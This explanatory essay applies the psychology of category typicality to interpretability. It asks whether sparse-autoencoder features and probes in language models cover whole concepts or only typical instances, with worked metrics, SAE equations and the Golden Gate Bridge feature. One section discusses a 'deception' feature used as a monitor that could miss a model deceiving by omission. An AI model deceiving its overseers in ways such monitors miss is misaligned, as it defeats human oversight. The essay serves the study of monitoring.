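# Do learned model features track whole concepts or only their typical instances?

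## Human categories and the question they raise for model features

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its main methods breaks the internal activity of a language model into many parts called features, each of which becomes active ("fires") on only some texts. Researchers name the features after concepts such as "bird", "deception" or "harmful request". Psychologists have known since the 1970s that some members of such categories are much better examples than others, and that people often disagree about whether borderline cases belong.

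Suppose a researcher finds a feature that fires on sentences about robins and sparrows, and labels it "bird". If the feature represents the whole concept, it should also fire on sentences about penguins. But the robin and sparrow sentences fit other labels just as well, and the feature might instead respond to small animals that sing in gardens. Noba's psychology teaching text *Categories and Concepts* uses nearly the same example to explain why categories are hard for machines. A learning program that has seen a robin, a swallow and a duck, all marked as birds, may still fail to recognise a peacock.

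### How people sort things into categories

For a long time, the standard view was that each category has a definition. Evans and Green (2006), in *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models*, trace this classical theory back to Aristotle and illustrate it with "bachelor", defined as an unmarried adult male. Each of the three conditions is necessary and together they are sufficient, so all bachelors belong to the category equally.

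Ludwig Wittgenstein offered the word "game" as a counterexample. In a passage that Evans and Green quote, he asks the reader to look for what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common. Many games have a winner and a loser, but patience does not, and neither does a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Wittgenstein concluded that games share a family resemblance, in which attributes overlap from case to case but none is common to all. Similarly, in the set AB, BC, CD and DE, neighbouring items share a letter, but no letter appears in every item.

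Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, collected data where Wittgenstein had argued from examples. In 1973 she asked people how well six items in each of eight categories fitted their idea of the category. The ratings predicted how quickly people could judge sentences of the form "A robin is a bird". Six items is a small sample, and Rosch had chosen them to span a wide range. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) repeated the exercise with 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including "bird". 209 students rated each item from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). They agreed closely, and when Rosch split them at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. In the ranking that Evans and Green reproduce, the robin came first among the birds, the sparrow second, and the penguin second from last, just above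 the bat.

People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins. How often people see each bird has some effect, but the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a reason to doubt that frequency is the main cause. A person may see rugs and tables every day, yet tables are still far more typical as furniture.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, gave a better explanation of typicality, based on how widely an item's attributes are shared within its category. They took twenty items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. They weighted each attribute by how many of the category's twenty items had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. These scores correlated closely with typicality ratings,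 from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Typical and untypical items had about equally many attributes, so typical items scored higher because more of the category shared theirs.

Rosch and Mervis also looked for attributes that all twenty members of a category had. They found exactly one in four of the categories and none in the other two. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is too broad to define fruit. The five most typical pieces of furniture had 13 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For vehicles, the counts were 36 and 2. Rosch and Mervis used this difference to explain why their subjects, and audiences who heard about the work, felt sure that all the members of a category must share many attributes, even when they could not name one that survived a counterexample. People who hear "furniture" think of chairs and sofas, which do have a lot in common.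 Anyone who names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly could make the same mistake.

Rosch and Mervis knew that their evidence from everyday categories was correlational, because they could not change the attributes of things like furniture. So they also built artificial categories from strings of letters, where they could control the overlap. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily, recognised them faster afterwards and rated them as better examples. This is good reason to think that shared attributes help produce typicality rather than just accompany it.

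A poor example of a category can still clearly belong to it, though, so typicality ratings don't show whether membership itself is ever in doubt. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested this. Thirty Princeton undergraduates gave yes-or-no answers to 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in each of two sessions, and a separate group of 24 rated how typical the items were. The students agreed with one another, and gave consistent answers across sessions, about whether chairs or cucumbers are furniture. They disagreed with one another, and often with their own earlier answers, about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, reports that people changed their answers as much as 25% of the time; *Nature of Categories* gives a figure of up to 22%.

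The second session matters because people who merely disagreed with one another could each still have a sharp boundary, drawn in a slightly different place. Someone who accepts bookends one month and rejects them the next has no such boundary, or cannot find it consistently, which is what psychologists mean by a fuzzy boundary.

Three theories compete to explain these results. The classical theory fits them worst, although the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that words have precise meanings that speakers only partly know, which would explain the wavering. According to prototype theory, people carry an abstract summary of a category and accept a new thing as a member if it matches the summary closely enough to pass some threshold. Hampton explains that this mechanism produces both effects, because things far above the threshold are typical and things close to it are borderline cases.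 According to exemplar theory, people instead remember particular instances and put a new thing in the category whose remembered instances it resembles most on average. Since both prototypes and exemplars predict graded typicality and hesitation at the edge, ratings alone cannot decide between them, and Rosch warned in 1978 against inferring a theory of mental representation directly from these effects. Likewise, a feature that fires more strongly on robins than on penguins does not show whether the model holds something like a summary, a set of remembered instances, or neither.

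### Typicality, membership and certainty

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. Membership is whether it belongs to the category. Certainty is how sure people are of their answer, and whether they agree. The three are easy to confuse because they are usually correlated. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's typicality and the share of people who called it a member.

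People called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than their typicality as fish would predict. These animals look like fish, which raises their ratings, but many people know they aren't fish. Tomatoes and olives don't look much like fruit, but people accepted them as fruit more often than their ratings would predict. Only 36 of the 482 items strayed this far from the prediction, so typicality is a decent guide to what people will say. It is least reliable when a thing's appearance and its underlying nature differ.

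A category can have better and worse examples and still have a clear boundary. Geeraerts (1989), in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory*, points out that educated English speakers know that a penguin is a bird and a bat is not, yet a swallow is a more typical bird than an ostrich. Even a precisely defined category such as odd numbers has better and worse examples, so typicality ratings alone cannot show that a boundary is fuzzy. People can also disagree about membership when the boundary is clear, as the students in Hampton's analysis did about some candidate birds, although a zoologist would have had an answer.

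People can also be unsure whether something belongs to a category for different reasons. Hampton notes that two of the borderline items in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data were whether a euglena is an animal and whether a woman is. Someone who hesitates over the first may not know that a euglena is a single-celled organism that lives in ponds. People who hesitate over the second know what a woman is but are unsure how broadly the word "animal" applies, and more facts about women will not settle that.

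A score of 6 or 7 on Rosch's scale may go to an unusual bird, to something that is not a bird, or to an ordinary bird that few students had heard of. The instructions told students to give a 7 to anything that fitted their idea of the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", so the penguin and the bat appear next to each other at the bottom of the bird list. The titmouse is also near the bottom, between the ostrich and the emu, although it is a small songbird built much like those near the top. Hampton observes that people give poorer ratings to items they do not know, which probably explains the titmouse's score.

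This affects how one should judge a feature. If a "bird" feature does not activate on penguins, that is a mistake, because penguins are birds, however atypical. It is hard to call it a mistake when a "furniture" feature does not activate on bookends, because people disagree about whether bookends are furniture. The most one can ask is that the feature respond at an intermediate level to items people disagree about.

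### Directions, features, labels and probes

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and transforms the list through a series of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is an arrow in that space, and each text gets a score for how far its activations reach along the arrow. The score is calculated by multiplying each activation by a weight set by the direction and adding up the results.

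Whether a list of attributes can separate birds from other animals depends on how the attributes are weighted. Evans and Green list twelve attributes common among birds. The robin has all twelve. The ostrich has five: it lays eggs and has a beak, feathers, two wings and two legs, but it lacks others such as being small, flying and singing. A bat has two wings and two legs, is small and can fly, and if we also count its legs, tail and neck as short, it has seven. If every attribute counts equally, the bat scores higher than the ostrich, so no threshold can include the ostrich and exclude the bat. Giving more weight to feathers and beaks would solve the problem. A model's activations are not a tidy list of attributes, but a direction faces the same difficulty, because it can rank robins highest and still rank bats above ostriches.

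Researchers have two common ways of finding directions. The first, probing, starts from a concept. To build a probe for birds, researchers collect sentences about birds and sentences about other things, label them, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations alone. The choice of examples matters. If every bird sentence is about a robin or a sparrow, a probe that detects garden wildlife will do as well in training as one that detects birds. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

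A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, drawn from a large learned dictionary. It is trained on the activations alone, without being given any concepts to find. Each unit is a feature (some papers say "latent") with its own direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activations when it fires. A feature fires strongly on some inputs, weakly on others and not at all on most. Training favours features that rebuild the activations accurately with only a few active at once. It doesn't require any one feature to cover all birds and only birds, so the SAE may learn a different division if that rebuilds the activations more accurately or with fewer active features.

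In the last step, a person or another language model reads some texts that activate the feature, usually those that activate it most, and labels it with a short description of what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess about thousands of unread texts, based on a handful that activate the feature strongly.

### Measuring the fit between a feature and its label

A researcher can check the guess by testing the feature on texts whose subject is known. For example, a test set might have 100 sentences, 20 of them about birds. Twelve of the 20 are about robins, sparrows and other garden birds, and eight are about penguins, ostriches and chickens. The feature might fire on all twelve sentences about garden birds, on none of the other eight, and on three sentences that are not about birds, two about bats and one about a toy kite.

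Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are on instances of the concept. Of the feature's 15 firings, 12 were on bird sentences, so its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature fires. The feature fired on 12 of the 20 bird sentences, so its recall is 60%.

Neither number shows which birds the feature missed, and recall depends heavily on who wrote the test. If a second researcher tested the same feature on 19 garden birds and one penguin, recall would rise to 95%, though the feature would detect penguins no better than before. People who list the members of a category from memory tend to name the typical ones, so a test set made that way will probably consist mostly of them, and a feature that covers only typical instances will score higher on it than it should. Reporting recall separately for typical and untypical instances avoids this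 problem. Here that would give 100% for the garden birds and 0% for the rest.

Precision and recall both need a cut-off, a level of activity above which the feature counts as firing, but AUROC doesn't. It is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive than to a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a direction gives a robin 9, a sparrow 8 and a penguin 2, and gives a bat 4, a toy kite 3 and a chair 0. The robin and the sparrow score higher than all three non-birds, while the penguin scores higher than only the chair. The bird therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a bird and a non-bird, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

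AUROC can also be high when the direction ranks the penguin badly. If the test includes nine high-scoring garden birds instead of two, the direction ranks 28 of 30 pairs correctly. Its AUROC is then 0.93, which most people would consider good, but it still scores the penguin below a kite. It ranks only one of the penguin's three pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A feature can also miss the penguin when the ranking is perfect. If the penguin's score is raised to 5, every bird outranks every non-bird and the AUROC is 1, but a feature with a firing cut-off of 6 still doesn't fire on the penguin. In that case only the cut-off is wrong, which is much easier to fix.

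### From "bird" to "deception"

The question is whether a feature or probe covers the whole concept in its label or only the typical instances, and if it falls short, which instances it misses and why. The answer matters much more for a feature labelled "deception" than for one labelled "bird", because a developer might monitor the deception feature while a model works and investigate whenever it fires.

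In a typical deception, someone says something they believe is false in order to mislead. Many cases are less typical, such as a true statement chosen because the listener will draw the wrong conclusion from it, a fact left out of a report, or an answer that evades the question. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay argued in 1981 that even the word "lie" has a prototype rather than a strict definition. Deception is also like the whale, whose appearance is a poor guide to its category. The same false sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play, depending on what the speaker believes and intends.

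If the alarm fires on flat falsehoods but not on misleading truths, its recall will look excellent to a developer who tested it on a hundred flat falsehoods. But it will miss a model that deceives by leaving things out, and a developer who takes its silence as a sign of honesty will be wrong in the cases that are hardest to spot by reading the output. Some of the missed cases may be borderline, like bookends. People may disagree about whether a tactful omission deceives anyone, so the developer has to decide whether such cases count as deception before any test can show whether the alarm works on them.

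## How a sparse feature decides which instances count

A "bird" feature fires on a sentence about penguins only if the feature's score for that sentence exceeds a cut-off. The equations of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) show where the cut-off comes from and why it might exclude poor examples of a category but not good ones.

### The equations

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the equations for a set of SAEs that they trained on Google's Gemma 3 language models. The SAE takes in $x$, the model's activations at one layer. An encoder turns $x$ into one score per feature:

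$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$$

$W_{enc}$ is a grid of learned weights in which each row is one feature's direction. A feature's score is how far $x$ extends along that direction, plus a constant from the list $b_{enc}$. There are far more features than activations. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 to a million features.

A threshold then separates the features that fire from those that stay silent:

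$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature number $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. A decoder uses the active features to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M + b_{dec}$$

$M$ is the number of features, $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds when it fires, and $b_{dec}$ is another list of constants. Every $d_i$ has length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

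$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. In the second term, $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one, which is the same whether the feature fires strongly or weakly.

The threshold rule above is called JumpReLU. Other designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which sets every threshold to zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of all the activities, instead of $\lVert f \rVert_0$. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ highest scores for each input, setting the rest to zero.

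### Why weak instances can fall silent

The effect of the cost is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that all the dictionary directions are at right angles to one another, and ignore the constants. Let $a_i$ be the projection of $x$ onto $d_i$, meaning how far $x$ reaches along it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error splits into separate parts:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = r^2 + (a_1 - f_1)^2 + (a_2 - f_2)^2 + \dots$$

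The remainder $r^2$ is the part of $x$ that no feature can rebuild. *ROCKET* (2026), a paper about compressing models, gives a short proof of the same decomposition. With this decomposition, we can work out the best activity for each feature separately.

If a feature with a positive projection $a$ fires, its best activity is $a$, which leaves no error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss. If it doesn't fire, it adds no penalty but leaves an error of $a^2$. So firing lowers the loss only if $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$.

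With an L1 penalty, the quantity to minimise is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $a$ is the instance's projection onto the feature and $f$ is the feature's activity. The slope is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$, but activity cannot be negative, so the best choice is $\max(0, a - \lambda/2)$. This rule subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every projection larger than $\lambda/2$ and sets the rest to zero. Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012) derive the same rule for statistical regression in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*.

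Now suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and that three sentences have the following (invented) projections onto a bird direction:

| Sentence about | Projection $a$ | $a^2$ | Activity with a fixed cost | Activity with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | 1.3 | 1.69 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| a hawk | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| a penguin | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.35 |

With a fixed penalty, the feature doesn't activate on the penguin sentence, because activating would add 0.5 to the loss and leaving it off adds only 0.36. The penguin's activations have some component along the bird direction, but it is too small to offset the penalty. With the L1 penalty, the feature activates on all three sentences, but its activation shrinks by 42% for the penguin and only 19% for the robin.

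This result assumes that less typical birds have weaker projections. The derivation shows only that weak projections drop out. A sentence explaining that penguins are flightless birds could easily have a stronger projection onto a bird direction than a passing mention of a robin. Only experiments can show how often projection strength follows typicality.

Real SAEs also differ from the simplified case in that many of their feature directions overlap. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, and SAE dictionaries typically have far more features than that. If a penguin feature fires and its direction overlaps with the bird direction, it may already supply most of the 0.6, leaving little for the bird feature to add. This is one cause of absorption, in which a specific feature accounts for part of what a general feature would otherwise represent.

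A real SAE also applies one threshold per feature to every input, rather than calculating the best choice for each sentence. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, showed that training pushes each threshold towards the point where, for inputs just at the threshold, using the feature reduces error on average by as much as the sparsity penalty for using it. Those inputs may include bats and kites as well as penguins. A threshold high enough to exclude the bats will also exclude any penguin sentence with the same score, so a feature may miss atypical instances as a side effect of avoiding false positives.

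*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains a further problem with plain ReLU. The SAE measures a ReLU feature's strength from the point where the feature starts to fire, so raising that point to keep out false alarms distorts the strength of every real instance. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for this reason.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* provides some evidence for the shrinkage itself. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on activations from Pythia-70m, a small language model, the rebuilt activations were on average less than 90% as long as the originals in every layer but the last. But the shrinkage depended on how often a feature fired, which a simple model like the one above predicts it should not. The derivation is therefore a reason to check whether a feature misses penguins, but a poor basis for predicting how many it misses.

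### What one direction can pick out

A single direction with a threshold can capture a category even when its members have no attribute in common. Suppose that something belongs to a category if it has at least three of the attributes A, B, C and D. The members are ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD, and each attribute is missing from one of them. If every attribute counts for one point, all the members score 3 or 4 and everything else scores 2 or less, so a threshold of 2.5 captures the category exactly.

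Family resemblance is therefore not an obstacle in itself. ABCD serves as the prototype here, as it shares the most with the other members and has the highest score. If the threshold rises to 3.5, ABCD is the only member left, so the same direction can cover the whole category or only its best example, depending on the threshold.

Other categories defeat every threshold. Suppose that things with A and B belong, and so do things with C and D, but things with A and C don't, and neither do things with B and D. Insincere answers to a yes-or-no question follow this pattern. Let the attributes be:

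- A: the speaker says yes
- B: the speaker believes the answer is no
- C: the speaker believes the answer is yes
- D: the speaker says no

AB and CD are insincere answers, while AC and BD are sincere ones. Suppose that some set of weights $w$ and some threshold $t$ could separate them. Both insincere answers must score above the threshold:

$$w_A + w_B > t \quad \text{and} \quad w_C + w_D > t$$

Adding these together shows that the four weights sum to more than $2t$. Both sincere answers must score at or below the threshold:

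$$w_A + w_C \le t \quad \text{and} \quad w_B + w_D \le t$$

Adding these shows that the same four weights sum to $2t$ or less. Both cannot be true, so no weights and threshold will work.

Two features together can detect an insincere answer. One fires if the speaker says or believes yes (A or C), and the other fires if the speaker says or believes no (B or D), so both fire only when the speaker says one and believes the other. The texts that activate each feature most would be sincere answers, because a sincere yes scores two points on the first feature and a sincere no scores two points on the second. A researcher who labeled the features from those texts would not mention insincerity in either label.

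The proof assumes that the activations contain only these four attributes. But a language model can combine attributes, so a later layer might have a direction for the mismatch between what someone says and what they believe. A single threshold on that direction would be enough to capture the concept. So if no feature at one layer captures a concept, the model may still represent it somewhere else.

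### Concepts as regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treats human concepts geometrically too. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as temperature, weight or colour, each object is a point, and each concept is a region. Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories are convex, so anything between two members is probably a member too. The central point of such a region can serve as its prototype. Conversely, if each object is assigned to its nearest prototype, the resulting regions are always convex, because a flat boundary divides the points nearer to one prototype from those nearer to another.

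A convex region may still need more than one threshold. "Lukewarm" is a convex stretch of the temperature scale, but any feature that fires above its lower limit will also fire on boiling water. Excluding boiling water requires a second feature that fires only below the upper limit. Insincere answers are harder to separate because sincere and insincere answers cannot both form convex regions in the space of the four attributes. The point halfway between the two insincere answers is also halfway between the two sincere ones, so if both regions were convex, that point would have to be both sincere and insincere, which is impossible.

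Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general account of SAE features. They define a concept as a set of inputs, and compare it with the set of inputs on which a feature, or a group of features, fires. (A group counts as firing only when all its features do.) They distinguish three degrees of success:

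- **Detection.** The features fire on every instance of the concept. They may fire on other things too.
- **Separation.** They fire on every instance and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation.** Their firing region also matches the concept outside the data, to within some permitted error.

Detection means perfect recall, and separation means perfect recall and precision. A test on sentences about birds and chairs could show that a feature separates the two, but not whether it would fire on a sentence about a bat. The three degrees therefore matter for a safety monitor, which may have to process kinds of text that its developer never tested.

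Zhang and colleagues also prove when features can separate a concept's instances from everything else. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, so it includes everything between the set's members. A single ReLU feature can separate a concept only if the hull of its instances does not touch the hull of everything else. It cannot separate the insincere answers because the two hulls share a halfway point. A group of features has to meet a weaker condition, which is that no non-instance lies inside the hull of the instances. The insincere answers meet this condition, which is why the pair of features worked. These theorems show whether suitable features could exist, but not whether training will find them.

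Zhang and colleagues tested which features training finds by scoring them with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. In artificial data, they placed one cluster of points among several others. The best single ReLU feature scored 0.41 on that cluster, and seven features together scored 0.89, in the best of ten training runs. They then tested ten categories of real images and five star ratings for real reviews. Among ReLU SAEs, a group of features scored best on thirteen of these fifteen categories. When TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK feature scored best on twelve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition between TopK features gives each one a more flexible region than a ReLU feature can have.

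The choice of SAE affects which concepts a researcher can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies what each design assumes about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU features each fire on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK features suit concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. Since a TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every input, it also works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions, but "true" and "day of the week" probably do not.

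In tests on artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect F1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs rebuilt a cluster well only when $k$ was larger than its number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, in which a feature's activity depends on the distance between an input and a set of learned prototypes. This design resembles prototype theory. It scored a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test, and had the most selective features on activations from an image model. But it doesn't guarantee that a feature covers a whole concept. The researchers warn that if SpaDE uses too few features at a time, each may capture special cases instead of the general concept. They tested it on small or artificial systems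 and an image model, not on a large language model.

### Concepts spread over several features

A concept can also be divided among features that fire on different instances. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values form a continuous range or a cycle, such as years, temperatures and days of the week. In the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, these values lie along curves and curved surfaces. They trained five designs of SAE on the activations and found that features tiled these curves and surfaces, with each feature covering only a local part. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

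A model can have a good concept of a year even if its 1990s feature doesn't activate on "1974". Similarly, an SAE might have separate features for songbirds, seabirds and poultry that together cover birds very well. But many of the tiles that Bhalla and colleagues found overlapped, and rebuilding a concept took more features than its geometry required. It is also hard to know which features belong together without already having the concept in mind. If a researcher keeps adding features until every bird sentence activates at least one, recall will reach 100% whether or not the group is meaningful. The researcher therefore has to test the group on new sentences and report precision too.

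The division may also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They paired the features of two SAEs to make each pair as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same partner. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. In smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were. Even across nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

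At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that used ReLU and an L1 penalty than between those that used TopK. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs may disagree because there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve.

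If the bird feature in one SAE doesn't fire on penguins but the bird feature in another does, the gap comes from the first SAE, not the language model. Even a gap that appears in every SAE may come from how SAEs are trained. A probe can help check this. If it can recognise unfamiliar penguin sentences as being about birds, the activations contain that information.

### Four possible answers and how to tell them apart

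A feature labelled "bird" might cover birds in general, or only the central ones. It might cover birds with gaps that have nothing to do with typicality, as when it fires on robins and penguins but not on sparrows. Or it might respond to something that merely accompanies birds, such as flight. Measuring recall separately for typical and atypical birds goes a long way towards telling these apart, and adding some well-chosen sentences that are not about birds does most of the rest:

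| What the feature covers | Typical birds | Atypical birds | Bats, aeroplanes and kites in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in general | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Only central birds | Fires | Mostly silent | Silent |
| Birds, with gaps unrelated to typicality | Misses some | Misses about as many | Silent |
| Flight | Fires if the bird is flying | Fires if the bird is flying | Fires |

Judged by recall alone, a flight feature could look like a feature for typical birds, because typical birds fly more than atypical ones. The bats and aeroplanes help separate the two, and so does a robin sitting on its nest, which should activate a feature for typical birds but not one for flight. Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this when looking for features that represent the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired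 on at least 70% of the words beginning with it. The feature's firings roughly matched the letter only 5% of the time. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features seemed to respond to a letter being near the start of a word, which usually coincides with it being first.

The averages can also hide which instances a feature misses. A feature that misses every sparrow could have the same recall as one that misses a few sentences about each bird, so reporting recall for each kind of bird is also useful. Some misses will follow no obvious pattern. Researchers use the term "sensitivity" for how reliably a feature fires on new texts that resemble the ones it already fires on.

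Chance variation in a small sample can also look like a typicality effect. Suppose a feature's true firing rate is 75% for both typical and atypical bird sentences. In a test with only eight atypical sentences, it will still fire on five or fewer about a third of the time. Rarity can have the same effect, because atypical birds are often birds that people seldom write about. If a feature fires on the titmouse, which is unfamiliar but typically built, and misses penguins, rarity is unlikely to be the reason.

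## The Golden Gate Bridge and watermelon features: names taken from the strongest examples

Training leaves an SAE with numbered features and no names, sometimes millions of them, so researchers have handed most of the naming over to language models. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe the standard procedure, which Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 for neurons, the model's own computing units:

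1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record where the feature fires, and how strongly.
2. Collect some of the passages on which it fires, usually the strongest ones.
3. Show them to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the label.
4. Give the label to another language model and ask it to predict where the feature fires in new passages. Better predictions earn the label a higher score.

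Suppose a feature fires on 50,000 passages in the collection, and the labelling model reads only the 20 that activate it most strongly, or 0.04% of them. If all 20 are about robins and sparrows, the model will probably label the feature "birds", regardless of what the other 49,980 contain.

Step 4 exposes some bad labels. If the feature often fires on kites, and the test includes some of those weaker firings, the label "birds" will predict them badly. The test is much worse at exposing labels that cover things the feature doesn't fire on. The test passages where the feature doesn't fire usually come from random text, which seldom contains the instances that matter. If one passage in 10,000 is about penguins, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. So the label "birds" can get a nearly perfect score for a feature that never fires on penguins.

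A label also depends on which collection of text the researcher searched. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this in 2021 for BERT, an early language model from Google, and called it an interpretability illusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the result as evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. For example, a neuron's strongest examples might all be about hawks in a collection of nature writing and about fighter jets in a collection of news reports. A researcher who had only the nature writing would call it a hawk neuron, and nothing in the strongest passages would cast doubt on the name.

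### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Researchers had mostly used SAEs on much smaller models, and it was unclear whether they would work on a large one. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, though roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). The strongest activations of one now well-known feature were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

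The researchers wanted to know how reliably the bridge was present in the text when the feature fired. They called this specificity, and it is close to precision, but with grades in place of a yes or no. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about 1,000 activations of the feature on a four-point scale:

- **0:** the label has nothing to do with the passage.
- **1:** the label relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the word that activated the feature.
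- **2:** the label relates loosely to that word, or to the text around it.
- **3:** the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature.

Templeton and colleagues then compared the grades with activation strength. The strong activations all fitted the label well, and the fit got worse as the activations got weaker. Some weak activations were for similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. The same happened with the features for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose all four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the grades are probably better than they would be for a random sample of features.

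One possible reason they give for the decline, similar to prototype theory, is that a feature fires most strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. But the strength might instead reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present. The SAE might also have separated the concepts imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

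The Golden Gate Bridge is also an odd concept for studying typicality. Other San Francisco landmarks aren't the bridge, so the feature's weak activations on them show that its response tails off outside its concept, as if a bird feature fired faintly on bats. They don't show how it responds to untypical mentions of the bridge itself. The transit feature is a little more informative. It fired strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and also on wormholes, which few people would list as typical transit infrastructure. Its weak activations included assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

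Templeton and colleagues looked beyond one feature's top examples and tested it on cases they wrote by hand. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program, so it could have been a feature for typos, for Python or for mistakes in code. It also fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in walking directions written in English, and it fired on correctly spelled code that divided by zero. "Errors in code" fits all these results, whereas "typos" would include the English misspelling and leave out the division by zero. The researchers added that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspected that many features together cover them.

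*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label. Such text is hard to write without bias, and the feature might represent something narrower than its label, in which case text written to fit the label would often fail to activate it. As a basic check, the paper used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on English words. But the article's first sentence names the bridge, locates it and describes it, so it is a very typical mention. The check leaves open whether the feature would fire on a less typical mention, such as a tourist's complaint about "that big red thing in the fog".

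### Which London boroughs have a feature

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether every member of a category had its own feature. For each member, they gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled these features, and a person judged whether any label was specific to the thing in the prompt.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The SAE therefore either lacked features for the other boroughs or had features whose labels were too vague for the test to identify them.

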